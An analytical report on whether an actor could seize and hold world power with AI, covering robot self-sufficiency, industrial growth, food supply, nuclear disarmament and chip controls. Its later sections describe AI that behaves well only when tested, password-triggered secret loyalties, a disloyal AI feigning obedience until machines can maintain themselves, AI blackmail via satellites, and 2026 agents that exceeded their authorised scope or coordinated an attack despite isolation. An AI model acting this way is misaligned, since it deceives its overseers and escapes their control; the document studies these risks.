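Better software could also make up for lost chips. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, but each year the AI also found ways to do the same work with 10 per cent less computation, its workforce would not shrink. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. The computation needed to run a finished model may not fall as quickly, and such gains must eventually run out, but they could give a ruler many years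 to rebuild the factories.

### Whether AI could do without human labour

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer argues that it would be hard for AI to kill everyone. The RAND report behind the article, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists several things an AI would need to do this, including the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. An AI that governed people instead of killing them would need less self-sufficiency, because some of them could keep doing the repairs.

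In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. It would have to repair its power stations and buildings, mine raw materials, make chips and build the robots that do this work. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She also thought it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

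She debated the forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance of it happening within 20. His main example was a company that makes small pavement delivery robots. The robots worked well when he visited one of its sites, and six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee suspected that repairs and human help cost too much. A humanoid robot would have a harder job. A human body can work for decades, but few people would buy a robot if a motor in its elbow wore out every week.

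Cotra replied that humanoid robots are probably held back more by their AI than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. The two agreed on what would change their minds, including how fast production grows and how good robot hands become.

Lee's examples come from companies that had to make a profit. An actor trying to secure control of the world might pay for robots that broke every week, as long as it had other robots to fix them.

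They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason was that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra gave two reasons why AI might not have this problem. Companies will want to train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, since demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC. A very capable AI might also rediscover it by experiment. Her first reason suggests that an actor would do better to take over chip factories that were already automated than to automate them after a war.

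Cotra guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of people, although she says nobody has mapped the whole chain. Lee thinks the number will stay high because the work is spread out. Even if robots did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the rest.

The number of people needed matters less if they are easy to replace. Cotra and Lee both consider an AI that directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, and Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He hopes people would not tolerate it, but a conquered population might have little choice. A ruler with such an AI would still need millions of workers, but it could replace a striking engineer with almost anyone. The engineers who keep the power on could therefore lose much of their leverage well before AI became self-sufficient. An unwilling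 conscript could still do a lot of damage, especially inside a chip factory.

### How fast machines could build more machines

Holden Karnofsky argued in an influential 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), that AI could build up a physical base of its own. He assumed an AI that could do roughly what a remote worker can, and estimated that the computers used to train it could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. In his view, the copies would have no bodies at first, but they could earn money, recruit human allies and acquire property on which to build factories and robots.

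Karnofsky was writing about AI systems that turn against humanity and have to avoid being shut down. A government that already owned power stations and could requisition mines would have a much easier start. But his estimate is of the number of minds, and even with a hundred million extra engineers, construction would still have to wait for concrete to set.

According to Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion, growth would be gradual at first, with AI designing robots and managing the people who build them. Later, robots would build the factories that make more robots. In one simple example, an automated factory can copy itself in two years. If three-quarters of the factories are making copies at any time, their number grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling about every two and a half. The paper also estimates that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in under six months, since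 it would work about five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, made a much more detailed estimate of how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made into further growth. He assumed that the economy could build its own workers in the form of robots and chips. He based the estimate on the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity that aluminium smelters use or the aluminium that goes into aircraft.

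An automated economy would double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If it put only half its output into growth, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because a new factory is useless without new workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. According to Binder, minerals would not be a serious limit, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that avoided fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

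The start would be slower because few robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would reach tens of millions of units within a few years, enough for the smaller police forces a world ruler might need. Even on these optimistic figures, a ruler would have to keep control for several years with largely human labour.

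Input-output tables are good evidence about costs but poor evidence about bottlenecks. Binder finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate much. But if a war destroyed ASML, the most advanced lithography machines might be unavailable at any price, and a table of 402 industries has no row for ASML. His calculation also assumes that AI can operate robots as well as people can work with their hands. He argues that an AI able to do every job people can do remotely could also do this, but Lee would disagree.

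*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a much slower timetable. Its title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that reasoning is often easier to automate than the movement and perception that come naturally to small children. In the paper's worked example, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years but the physical work only after 92. The gap of 80 years follows from assuming that physical work takes ten million times as much computation per hour as cognitive work, and that the supply of computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. If computing power doubled every year, which is still slower than AI computing has grown recently, the gap would shrink to 23 years.

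Other sceptics think people and organisations will be the bottleneck. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, however quickly the models improve. Electric motors did little for factories for about forty years, until owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work around them. Binder answers that such delays would only postpone the explosion, and that an AI able to do any job would spread more like a wave of skilled immigrants than like a new kind of machine. A dictator could also force every factory to adopt AI at once, but he would still need time to find out which arrangements worked, and he might be slow to hear about failures.

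Binder also considers what would happen if machines never learned to do some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good answer to an economist who doubts that growth could be so fast, but a ruler would still be exposed to a strike by those workers.

### What eight billion people need

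The world's farmers grow about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, or roughly a kilogram per person per day. People eat less than half of this directly, and most of the rest feeds animals or becomes fuel. Stocks from earlier harvests come to about 900 million tonnes, which would last less than four months at the usual rate of use. If nobody fed grain to animals and everyone lived on 600 grams a day, or about 2,100 calories, the stocks would last six months. But roughly half of the stocks are in China, so someone would have to ship much of that grain to other countries.

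Fewer than 2 million seafarers work on the ships that carry more than four-fifths of world trade by volume. In theory they could stop most of the world's trade, but it is hard for them to refuse to work while they are at sea. When governments closed their borders in 2020, about 400,000 seafarers had to stay on board after their contracts ended, and most kept working.

A ruler could leave most of this trade to farmers, merchants and shipping lines, as long as the ports stayed open, the banks could process payments and fuel kept arriving.

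People would need some of the same supplies as the machines. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and without that fertiliser the world's farms could feed only about half of today's population. If a ruler took the gas to generate electricity for data centres, the next harvests would shrink. A long power cut would stop water pumps and hospitals as well as computers. People would also need medicines such as insulin. Three companies make most of the world's supply, and without it many people with type 1 diabetes would die within days or weeks.

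Rulers can stay in power through a famine, because starving villagers are often too weak and scattered to revolt. Stalin did so in 1932 and 1933, when famine killed millions of people in Ukraine and elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Britain ruled India for another four years after the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about 3 million people.

It is also hard to make people obey by withholding food. Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944 at the request of their government in exile, and Germany responded by blocking food shipments to the western Netherlands. About 20,000 people died of hunger in the following months, but the strike lasted until the country's liberation. A ruler that depended on people's work would also starve its own labour force by withholding food.

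### Feeding Germany and Japan after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies had to feed the countries they had defeated. The Japanese rice harvest of 1945 was the worst in decades, and in May 1946 about 250,000 people protested over food in front of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, warned Washington that if it didn't send food it would have to send more troops.

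In March 1946 the British cut the normal ration in their zone of Germany to about 1,000 calories a day, around half of what an adult needs. That July, Britain began to ration bread at home, which it had never done during the war, partly because it had to send grain to Germany. Coal miners in the Ruhr received much larger rations than other Germans because Europe urgently needed their coal. Even so, around 300,000 of them struck for a day in April 1947 over the food shortage.

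From 1946 to 1952, the United States gave about $4.3 billion in aid to Germany and $2.2 billion to Japan. The aid to Japan would be worth about $25 billion today, or roughly $45 a year for each inhabitant. At that rate, aid for 8.2 billion people would cost about $370 billion a year. That is well under 1 per cent of world output, so an actor rich enough to conquer the world could afford it.

Getting the goods would be much harder. American aid came from a country whose farms and factories were undamaged by the war, and which made about half of the world's manufactured goods in 1945. A world ruler would have no outside country to import food from, so after a war that had damaged every continent, it would need at least one large region still intact. It would also have to give some of that region's food to the people it had conquered, as the British did with their grain, and this might make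 it unpopular at home.

### The cost of winning by destruction

The Allies had caused part of the shortage. In the last winter of the war they bombed Germany's railways and canals so heavily that coal could no longer reach its factories and power stations. This helped to defeat Germany, but the damage then delayed food and coal for the people the Allies had to keep alive. American submarines, aircraft and mines also sank most of Japan's merchant fleet, so after the surrender the United States had to ship food to a country with few ships of its own.

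Anyone trying to gain control through AI would have the same problem with machines. Power stations, ports and communications are tempting targets in a war because the enemy depends on them, but the winner would need them afterwards. On Binder's figures, a war that destroyed half of industry would set an automated economy back by one doubling, which takes about a year once robots are building robots but several years at the start, when the ruler would be weakest.

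Losing only the chip factories might not be fatal. If rebuilding them took five years and 9 per cent of the ruler's chips failed each year, it would still have about 62 per cent of them at the end, which might be enough if it had started with a surplus. But if it had also lost its repair crews and spare parts, it would have 5 to 30 per cent of its systems left at IBM's failure rates.

A conqueror that could disarm its rivals almost without violence would avoid much of this damage, but the defeated could still cause a lot of it themselves. After American troops reached Baghdad in 2003, looters stripped government buildings and pulled down power lines for their copper. The occupiers took until October to restore electricity production to its pre-war level, and long power cuts in the summer heat turned many Iraqis against them. Chip factories are far more delicate than power lines, and ASML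 can reportedly disable its chipmaking machines in Taiwan remotely if China invades. An invader might then capture the factories but be unable to make advanced chips without the cooperation of the people who had disabled the machines.

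## How could defeated or rival powers be kept from rearming?

A conqueror would want to capture its rivals' chip factories intact, but it would have to find and destroy their nuclear weapons. If even one enemy kept a working nuclear force, the conqueror would have to bargain with it. North Korea is poor and has only about 60 warheads, yet no country has invaded it since it acquired them. Iraq had none when the United States invaded in 2003. Chinese support and the thousands of guns North Korea has within range of Seoul also help deter an invasion, but the warheads make one far more dangerous.

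A surviving rival might be too weak to govern anyone else, but it could shelter the ruler's opponents, demand a say over neighbouring countries and threaten the ruler's data centres. An independent AI programme would be a less immediate danger, but over time it might design new weapons or corrupt the ruler's AI. The ruler would therefore have to keep rivals from rearming for as long as it wanted to stay in power.

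### Weapons that survive the first attack

Nuclear states deter one another mainly through second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then devastate the attacker. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides have such forces. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, stop the launch order from reaching them, or shoot down whatever the enemy launched.

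*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for use. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on missiles on high alert.

| State | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
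|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 |
| United States | about 3,700 |
| China | about 620 |
| France | about 290 |
| United Kingdom | about 225 |
| India | about 190 |
| Pakistan | about 170 |
| Israel | about 90 |
| North Korea | about 60 |

A conqueror would start with a poor estimate of how many nuclear weapons it had to find. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia was a source of official figures until it expired in February 2026. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March that Russia had about 4,600 usable warheads, while Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400, a difference about the size of India's whole arsenal.

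Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Britain has four and keeps at least one at sea at all times, China has six, and India has three. Russia and China also have missiles on mobile launchers that can leave their bases in a crisis. Missiles in underground silos can't move, but an attacker needs a near-direct hit on each silo before its missile launches.

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if someone can still order their use after the capital is destroyed. States therefore spread out their command posts and prepare backups. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead.

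*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses a proposal for an American system of this kind that would use AI. Supporters of the proposal think guaranteed retaliation would strengthen deterrence, while opponents fear the system could start a war by mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An attack on such a state's leaders could then set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

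*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would pay. If the strike has a probability π of success, wins a prize worth *V*, costs *I* to carry out and brings destruction worth *D* if it fails, it pays only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 60 per cent. Leaving out *I*, the prize would have to be worth two-thirds as much as the destruction for the attack to be worthwhile. At 99 per cent for each submarine, the chance of sinking all ten is 90 per cent, and the prize need only be worth about a tenth as much as the destruction. Few leaders would accept a one-in-ten risk of losing their cities, but someone who expected to rule the world permanently might give *V* an enormous value.

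The paper contrasts this standoff with a race to build AGI. It assumes that the winner of the race would dominate the loser in every field, leaving the loser unable to retaliate, so waiting would not make a state safer. But a loser with submarines at sea could still retaliate unless the winner's AI had found a way to stop them.

### Whether AI could find the hidden weapons

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could make a disarming strike affordable. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks such a strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a state can't afford to defend itself against a large arsenal. But if AI did most of the engineering and cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000,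 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for each missile, defence would be cheaper than attack.

Pimpale believes AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could add silos and submarines, but might pay more for each one than the leader would pay to neutralise it.

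Pimpale's own figures imply a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and finance, legal work and other overheads take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, making and launching the rockets would also have to become two-thirds to four-fifths cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this further saving, because a satellite part that sells for $100,000 may contain components worth only a few thousand dollars.

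Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, may cost $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). A tenfold saving would cut that to $120 billion, while a threefold saving would leave it at $400 billion.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about submarines. Sanchez examined the technologies that might make submarines easy to find and concluded that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out a signal, could improve detection. The improvement is gradual, and Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

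Pimpale has more confidence in satellites. He cites research showing that radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake, and says lasers could find submarines up to 200 metres down. But he concedes that the lasers need clear weather and that satellites would reveal a submarine only for a while. An attacker has to know where every submarine is at the same moment, so the plan depends on underwater drones that don't yet exist in the necessary form.

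Launchers on land are easier to see but also hard to track. With about 500 ordinary observation satellites, one would pass over a given place roughly every six hours. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 250 kilometres away by the next pass. Cutting the gap to five minutes would take nearly 38,000 satellites, more than twice the number of active satellites in orbit today.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast research will go. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*. In SLDinfo's summary of the scenario, *AI and International Security* (2026), navies would have technology by 2040 that nobody had expected before the end of the century. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment by then. At that speed,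 Sanchez's decades might pass in a few years. But faster research helps only if there are better sensing methods to discover, and seawater will still absorb light and radio waves.

States would also try to protect their weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but warns that strategic systems take a very long time to modify. For example, the first Columbia-class submarine is 17 months behind schedule and will not go on patrol before 2031. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, concludes that nuclear weapons only give a state without comparable AI more time. Even a few years could be valuable, since the state could use that time to build better AI or to attack the leading state's AI.

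In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about such a preventive war. They also expect that AI-steered weapons will threaten command centres and that AI-based intelligence will help locate warheads. A state that believed these predictions might strike while its own forces still worked, even if Sanchez was right that they were safe.

### Sabotaging an AI programme before it succeeds

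Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could keep any state from trying for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later became Meta's AI chief. They distinguish two advantages that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome its rivals' nuclear forces and treat those rivals however it liked.

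Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would wait for a rival to gain such a monopoly. A threatened power would spy on the rival's AI project, then use cyberattacks to sabotage the training, and bomb the data centres or their power supply if nothing else worked. Since every government can foresee this, none should make an open bid for dominance. The three writers call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. To keep it stable, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities.

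MAIM would be harder to operate than nuclear deterrence because the response has to come before the disaster. Satellites can detect a missile launch or a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside the data centre are answering customers' questions or designing weapons. A rival might also improve its AI with a better training method, without constructing a new building that satellites could detect.

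The best time to attack is also unclear. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only if it comes early, because a leader with a large advantage will already have trained very capable AI. Copies of that AI could survive the loss of the data centre that produced it. But early on, the project would look much like any other company's, and the attacker would have little evidence to show its allies.

Sabotage may also gain very little time. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Bombing would do more damage, but Pimpale expects direct attacks on data centres or researchers to start wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the superpowers spent decades developing procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war and have no such procedures for AI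 more advanced than people. A supporter of MAIM could answer that the risk of war makes the threat effective, but it does so only if governments know which actions would provoke an attack.

Once an actor had disarmed everyone else, it could use the same methods to wreck any new AI project, though it would still have to find it. It would not have to fear retaliation, so the risk of escalation would largely disappear.

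### Inspecting a defeated country

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, regularly inspected the sites Iraq had declared but did not discover the programme.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but Iraq often obstructed them. That September it trapped a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors wouldn't hand back documents about the nuclear programme. Until 1995, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors still supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and dismantled the nuclear programme.

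UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned only in November 2002. The American and British governments claimed that Iraq still had banned weapons and invaded in March 2003, but found no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not prove that they were gone. A world ruler could likewise overlook a real programme in one country and attack another over a programme that didn't exist.

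The AI would not need many inspectors. The IAEA has only a few hundred for the whole world. If a country of 20 million people needed 200, a generous estimate for Iraq in the 1990s, a world of 8.2 billion would need 82,000, far fewer than the 33 million machines in even the smallest robot police force. But the IAEA manages with so few because most governments declare their nuclear material and let inspectors in. Iraq gave in only under bombing, threats of more bombing and a trade embargo that impoverished its people.

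Someone would also have to go on punishing violations for decades. After the First World War the Allies limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and sent inspectors, but Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. The inspectors left in 1927, and when Hitler openly began to rearm in 1935, Britain and France did not use force to stop him. An AI that ruled the world would have an easier task in some ways, since its enemies would have no friendly country to train in and it would not lose interest in checking. It would still have to attack or punish people over weapons they had not yet used, and each mistake would give others a reason to resist.

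Disarmament would have to be almost perfect to remove the nuclear threat. If the ruler found 99.9 per cent of today's 12,187 warheads, about 12 would still be missing. A hidden warhead would become unreliable without maintenance, but the plutonium or uranium inside it lasts for thousands of years.

### Keeping track of chips

A large new AI programme needs tens of thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes controlling advanced AI chips much as governments control the materials for nuclear weapons. Officials would record who bought each chip and check that it stayed with the buyer. Manufacturers could also design chips to run only in approved locations and with current permission, and to connect only to approved chips. The ruler could inspect data centres as well.

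| Measure | What it could catch or prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of sales | Large purchases by unknown buyers | Misses chips sold before it began |
| Location checks | Chips smuggled to another region | Owners may tamper with the chips |
| Permission that expires | Long use of a stolen chip | A thief who copied the key could authorise any chip |
| Limits on connections | Secret training on thousands of chips | Does little about AI that runs on a few chips |
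| Visits and power monitoring | Large data centres | A small site uses no more power than a workshop |

The speed of light makes some location checks hard to fake. If a chip returns an authentic reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that the chip is not on another continent, but it is too imprecise to confirm that the chip is in the right building.

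Even a thorough count would miss a lot of hardware. Suppose the world had 10 million advanced AI chips and the ruler traced 99.9 per cent of them. By Meta's own figures, training its largest Llama 3 model took about 31 million chip-hours, so the 10,000 missing chips could repeat that training in a little over four months. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after four years about 125 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, so a fixed limit on the size of data centres would soon be useless.

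Hidden researchers might not keep up that pace, because much of the progress has come from companies that run huge numbers of experiments. They would also lose perhaps 4 to 9 per cent of their chips each year and have trouble buying more, since the ruler would control the few factories that make them.

Open-weight models are a harder problem because they are already trained. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight chips can run it. The ruler could not recall downloaded copies, and to find them all it would have to search homes and offices everywhere.

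These models would probably be much weaker than the ruler's AI, but they could still help an underground group write software, plan attacks or design weapons. Controls on chips would therefore work better against a rival that wanted to match the ruler than against many small groups that only wanted to hurt it.

### What satellites can and cannot do

Satellites would help the ruler watch disarmed countries. Radar can show new construction at night and through clouds, and other sensors pick up heat and radio signals. Governments already use satellites this way, and AI could examine far more images than human analysts can.

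Satellites could also give an AI a means of attack. If it gained control of several hundred commercial satellites, it could interfere with the position and timing signals that aircraft, mobile phone networks and stock exchanges use. It could threaten to continue until governments met its demands, or collect evidence of officials' secrets to blackmail them.

But controlling satellites would not be enough on its own to keep control of the world. Less than 5 per cent of global communication travels by satellite, and governments could switch to other systems. Rubidium clocks can replace the GPS timing signal for about three days, and caesium clocks for about eight months. A complete loss of GPS would cost the United States around $1 billion a day, about a tenth of the daily cost of the Covid-19 pandemic. Several states can also track and destroy satellites, and an AI with no launch sites or factories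 on the ground could not replace the ones it lost.

A ruler with forces on the ground would not have this weakness, and it could use satellites to decide where to send them. But a satellite picture can't show whether a new warehouse contains chips or furniture, so the ruler would have to send someone to look inside.

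## Would the AI stay loyal, and how long could its rule last?

A ruler with no armed rivals left would still be in danger from the people closest to him. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik 2012) records how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds lost it in ways their country's rules didn't allow, such as a coup, an assassination or an invasion. More than two-thirds of those were removed by insiders, meaning members of the government, the army or the security forces. Insiders therefore removed nearly half of the dictators who lost power.

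Coups led by generals also succeed more often than coups led by junior officers, so the people a dictator trusts most are the ones best able to overthrow him. Their need for accomplices protects him, because an accomplice may report the plot. If ten people know about a plot and each has a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the plot has about a one-in-three chance of staying secret.

A ruler who replaced his generals and ministers with obedient AI would no longer have to worry about them plotting against him. But he would depend on one system for work he used to divide among hundreds of people who watched one another. If that system turned against him, it would need no accomplices, because it would already run the army, the police and his communications. He might not notice in time, since no person could follow the reasoning of the system's millions of copies. He might also be unable to stop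 it, because his orders would have to pass through it.

### How the ruler could lose the AI

The AI's aims might differ from its instructions without anyone intending it. Developers reward behaviour they can observe, so a model that obeys and one that only behaves well under observation can pass the same tests. Instructions also leave gaps. For example, if a ruler told the AI to prevent any challenge to his policies, it might later stop him from changing them himself.

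A secret loyalty would be harder to find because someone had hidden it on purpose. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that some inputs are very hard for testers to produce but easy for an AI to recognise. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. An engineer could train an AI to obey the ruler until someone showed it the right two primes, and testers would be unable to discover that password.

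Finnveden and his co-authors would supervise the AI whenever it received such an input, and would examine its internal computations for hidden aims. People have understood small parts of a neural network in great detail, but only with a lot of work, so AI systems would probably have to inspect a whole network. If those systems came from the same developer as the AI they were inspecting, they might have the same secret loyalty.

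Someone could take over even a perfectly loyal AI by impersonating the ruler, or by tampering with an update before it reached the machines. Strict obedience makes this easier, because an AI trained never to question a valid password would carry out a strange order that a human general might first check with the ruler.

The ruler could require three of five trusted people to approve any important change. One stolen password would not be enough to make such a change, but any three of the five could depose him. They and the engineers who maintained the update system would be his new insiders. He would have far fewer people to watch than earlier dictators did, but each could do far more damage.

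Copies of one model would also share its faults. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning against the ruler. If he runs everything on copies of it, he has about a 40 per cent chance of losing control within fifty years. Suppose he instead divides the work among three systems built by different teams, so that any two can stop the third and he can replace it within the year. If they fail independently, the fifty-year risk falls to about 1.5 per cent. If one failure in ten has a cause common to all three, such as the same training data, the risk is about 6 per cent.

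Dictators have often done something similar with people, keeping a separate guard to watch the army. With AI, however, hiring three teams gives three groups a chance to plant a secret loyalty. The calculation also assumes that the systems would not cooperate against the ruler.

Even a loyal AI would need instructions about whom to obey after the ruler died. If he left control of it to his son, the son could use it to undo what his father had done. If he named nobody, everyone with a claim would rush to get the credentials. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead give the AI full control of the army and surveillance and direct it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Nobody alive would then have the authority to correct it.

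Co-rulers would face a similar problem while they were all alive. If two of them gave contradictory orders, the AI would need a rule for deciding which to follow, and anyone who could change that rule could end up ruling alone. With three co-rulers and majority voting, any two could order the AI to arrest the third.

### Whether using AI to seize power helps the AI seize it

A person who takes power through AI makes it easier for the AI to take power from him. He has to give the AI weapons or help it gain control of other people's. He also has to get rid of the inspectors and officials who might stop him, and they are the people most likely to notice if the AI were disloyal. He can't easily replace them, because most people would oppose his plan and he can't risk telling them about it.

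If the AI then hands him the power it has won, he has some evidence that it is loyal. This evidence is weaker the more likely a disloyal AI would have been to do the same. Suppose he at first thought loyalty and disloyalty equally likely. If only one disloyal AI in ten would have handed over power and waited for a better moment, he can now be about 91 per cent confident that his AI is loyal. If eight in ten would have done so, he can be only about 56 per cent confident.

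A disloyal AI would have good reason to wait while it still needed people to repair power stations and make chips. A human ruler would be useful to it during that time, since people might obey him more readily than they would obey a machine. Its good behaviour would therefore tell him little about its loyalty until machines could maintain themselves. The AI would then no longer need him, but he might feel safer than ever because he would no longer have to fear strikes.

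Once the ruler was dominant, though, he could be more careful. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution could ban competing AI, so it would not need the most capable system and could spend as much time and money as it liked on checking the one it had. They think AI at roughly the human level would be enough to keep control, and that inspectors of similar ability would have a reasonable chance of understanding it. But if the ruler had needed a far more capable AI to win power, he would first have to persuade or force it to accept a replacement.

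### Whether today's agents stay within their authority

Developers in 2026 could not rely on their most advanced agents to stay within the limits set for them. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes how supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company during a security test in July.

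Neither case shows that an AI would try to rule anyone. An agent may exceed its authority because that is the quickest way to finish a task, and better training may make this rarer. OpenAI found the problem with Astra before releasing it, so tests can catch at least some of this behaviour. Tests are less likely to catch a system that recognises them and behaves well in them.

A ruler could still lose power to an AI with no ambitions of its own. An agent in charge of an army could do enormous harm by ignoring a limit on its actions to complete an order faster. If separate agents can coordinate even when their developers have tried to isolate them, a ruler should also be wary of relying on three systems to keep one another in check. His systems would probably be very different from those of 2026, but he would have to solve the same problem with much more at stake.

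### The argument that such rule could last for millions of years

If the AI did stay loyal, its rule might outlast every government in history. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this kind of lock-in would become feasible with AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

The argument begins with storing the founders' goals. Writing preserves only a small part of what its authors thought, so nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought of a technology they never imagined. A computer could store an entire mind, such as a copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had discussed with the founders what they wanted in many situations.

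Computers can also protect stored data from random damage by keeping several copies of each bit and going by the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 checks. With eleven copies, it will be wrong in fewer than one in a billion. Storing the copies on several continents would protect the data from anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort to destroy it everywhere.

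The AI would then have to pursue the stored goals competently without gradually changing them. This is harder than storing them, because a useful AI has to keep learning, and what it learns might alter its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a version that inspectors have thoroughly tested, and having less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. If an argument kept changing the copies' aims, the institution could prevent its systems from encountering it. In the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy and technological progress.

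The institution would also have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. People could not harm it by going on strike, because AI would do all the essential work, so they would have to attack it. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution might have to prevent only three things: the building of weapons of mass destruction, the rise of a rival of similar strength, and unauthorised settlement of space, where such a rival could grow. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person at all times.

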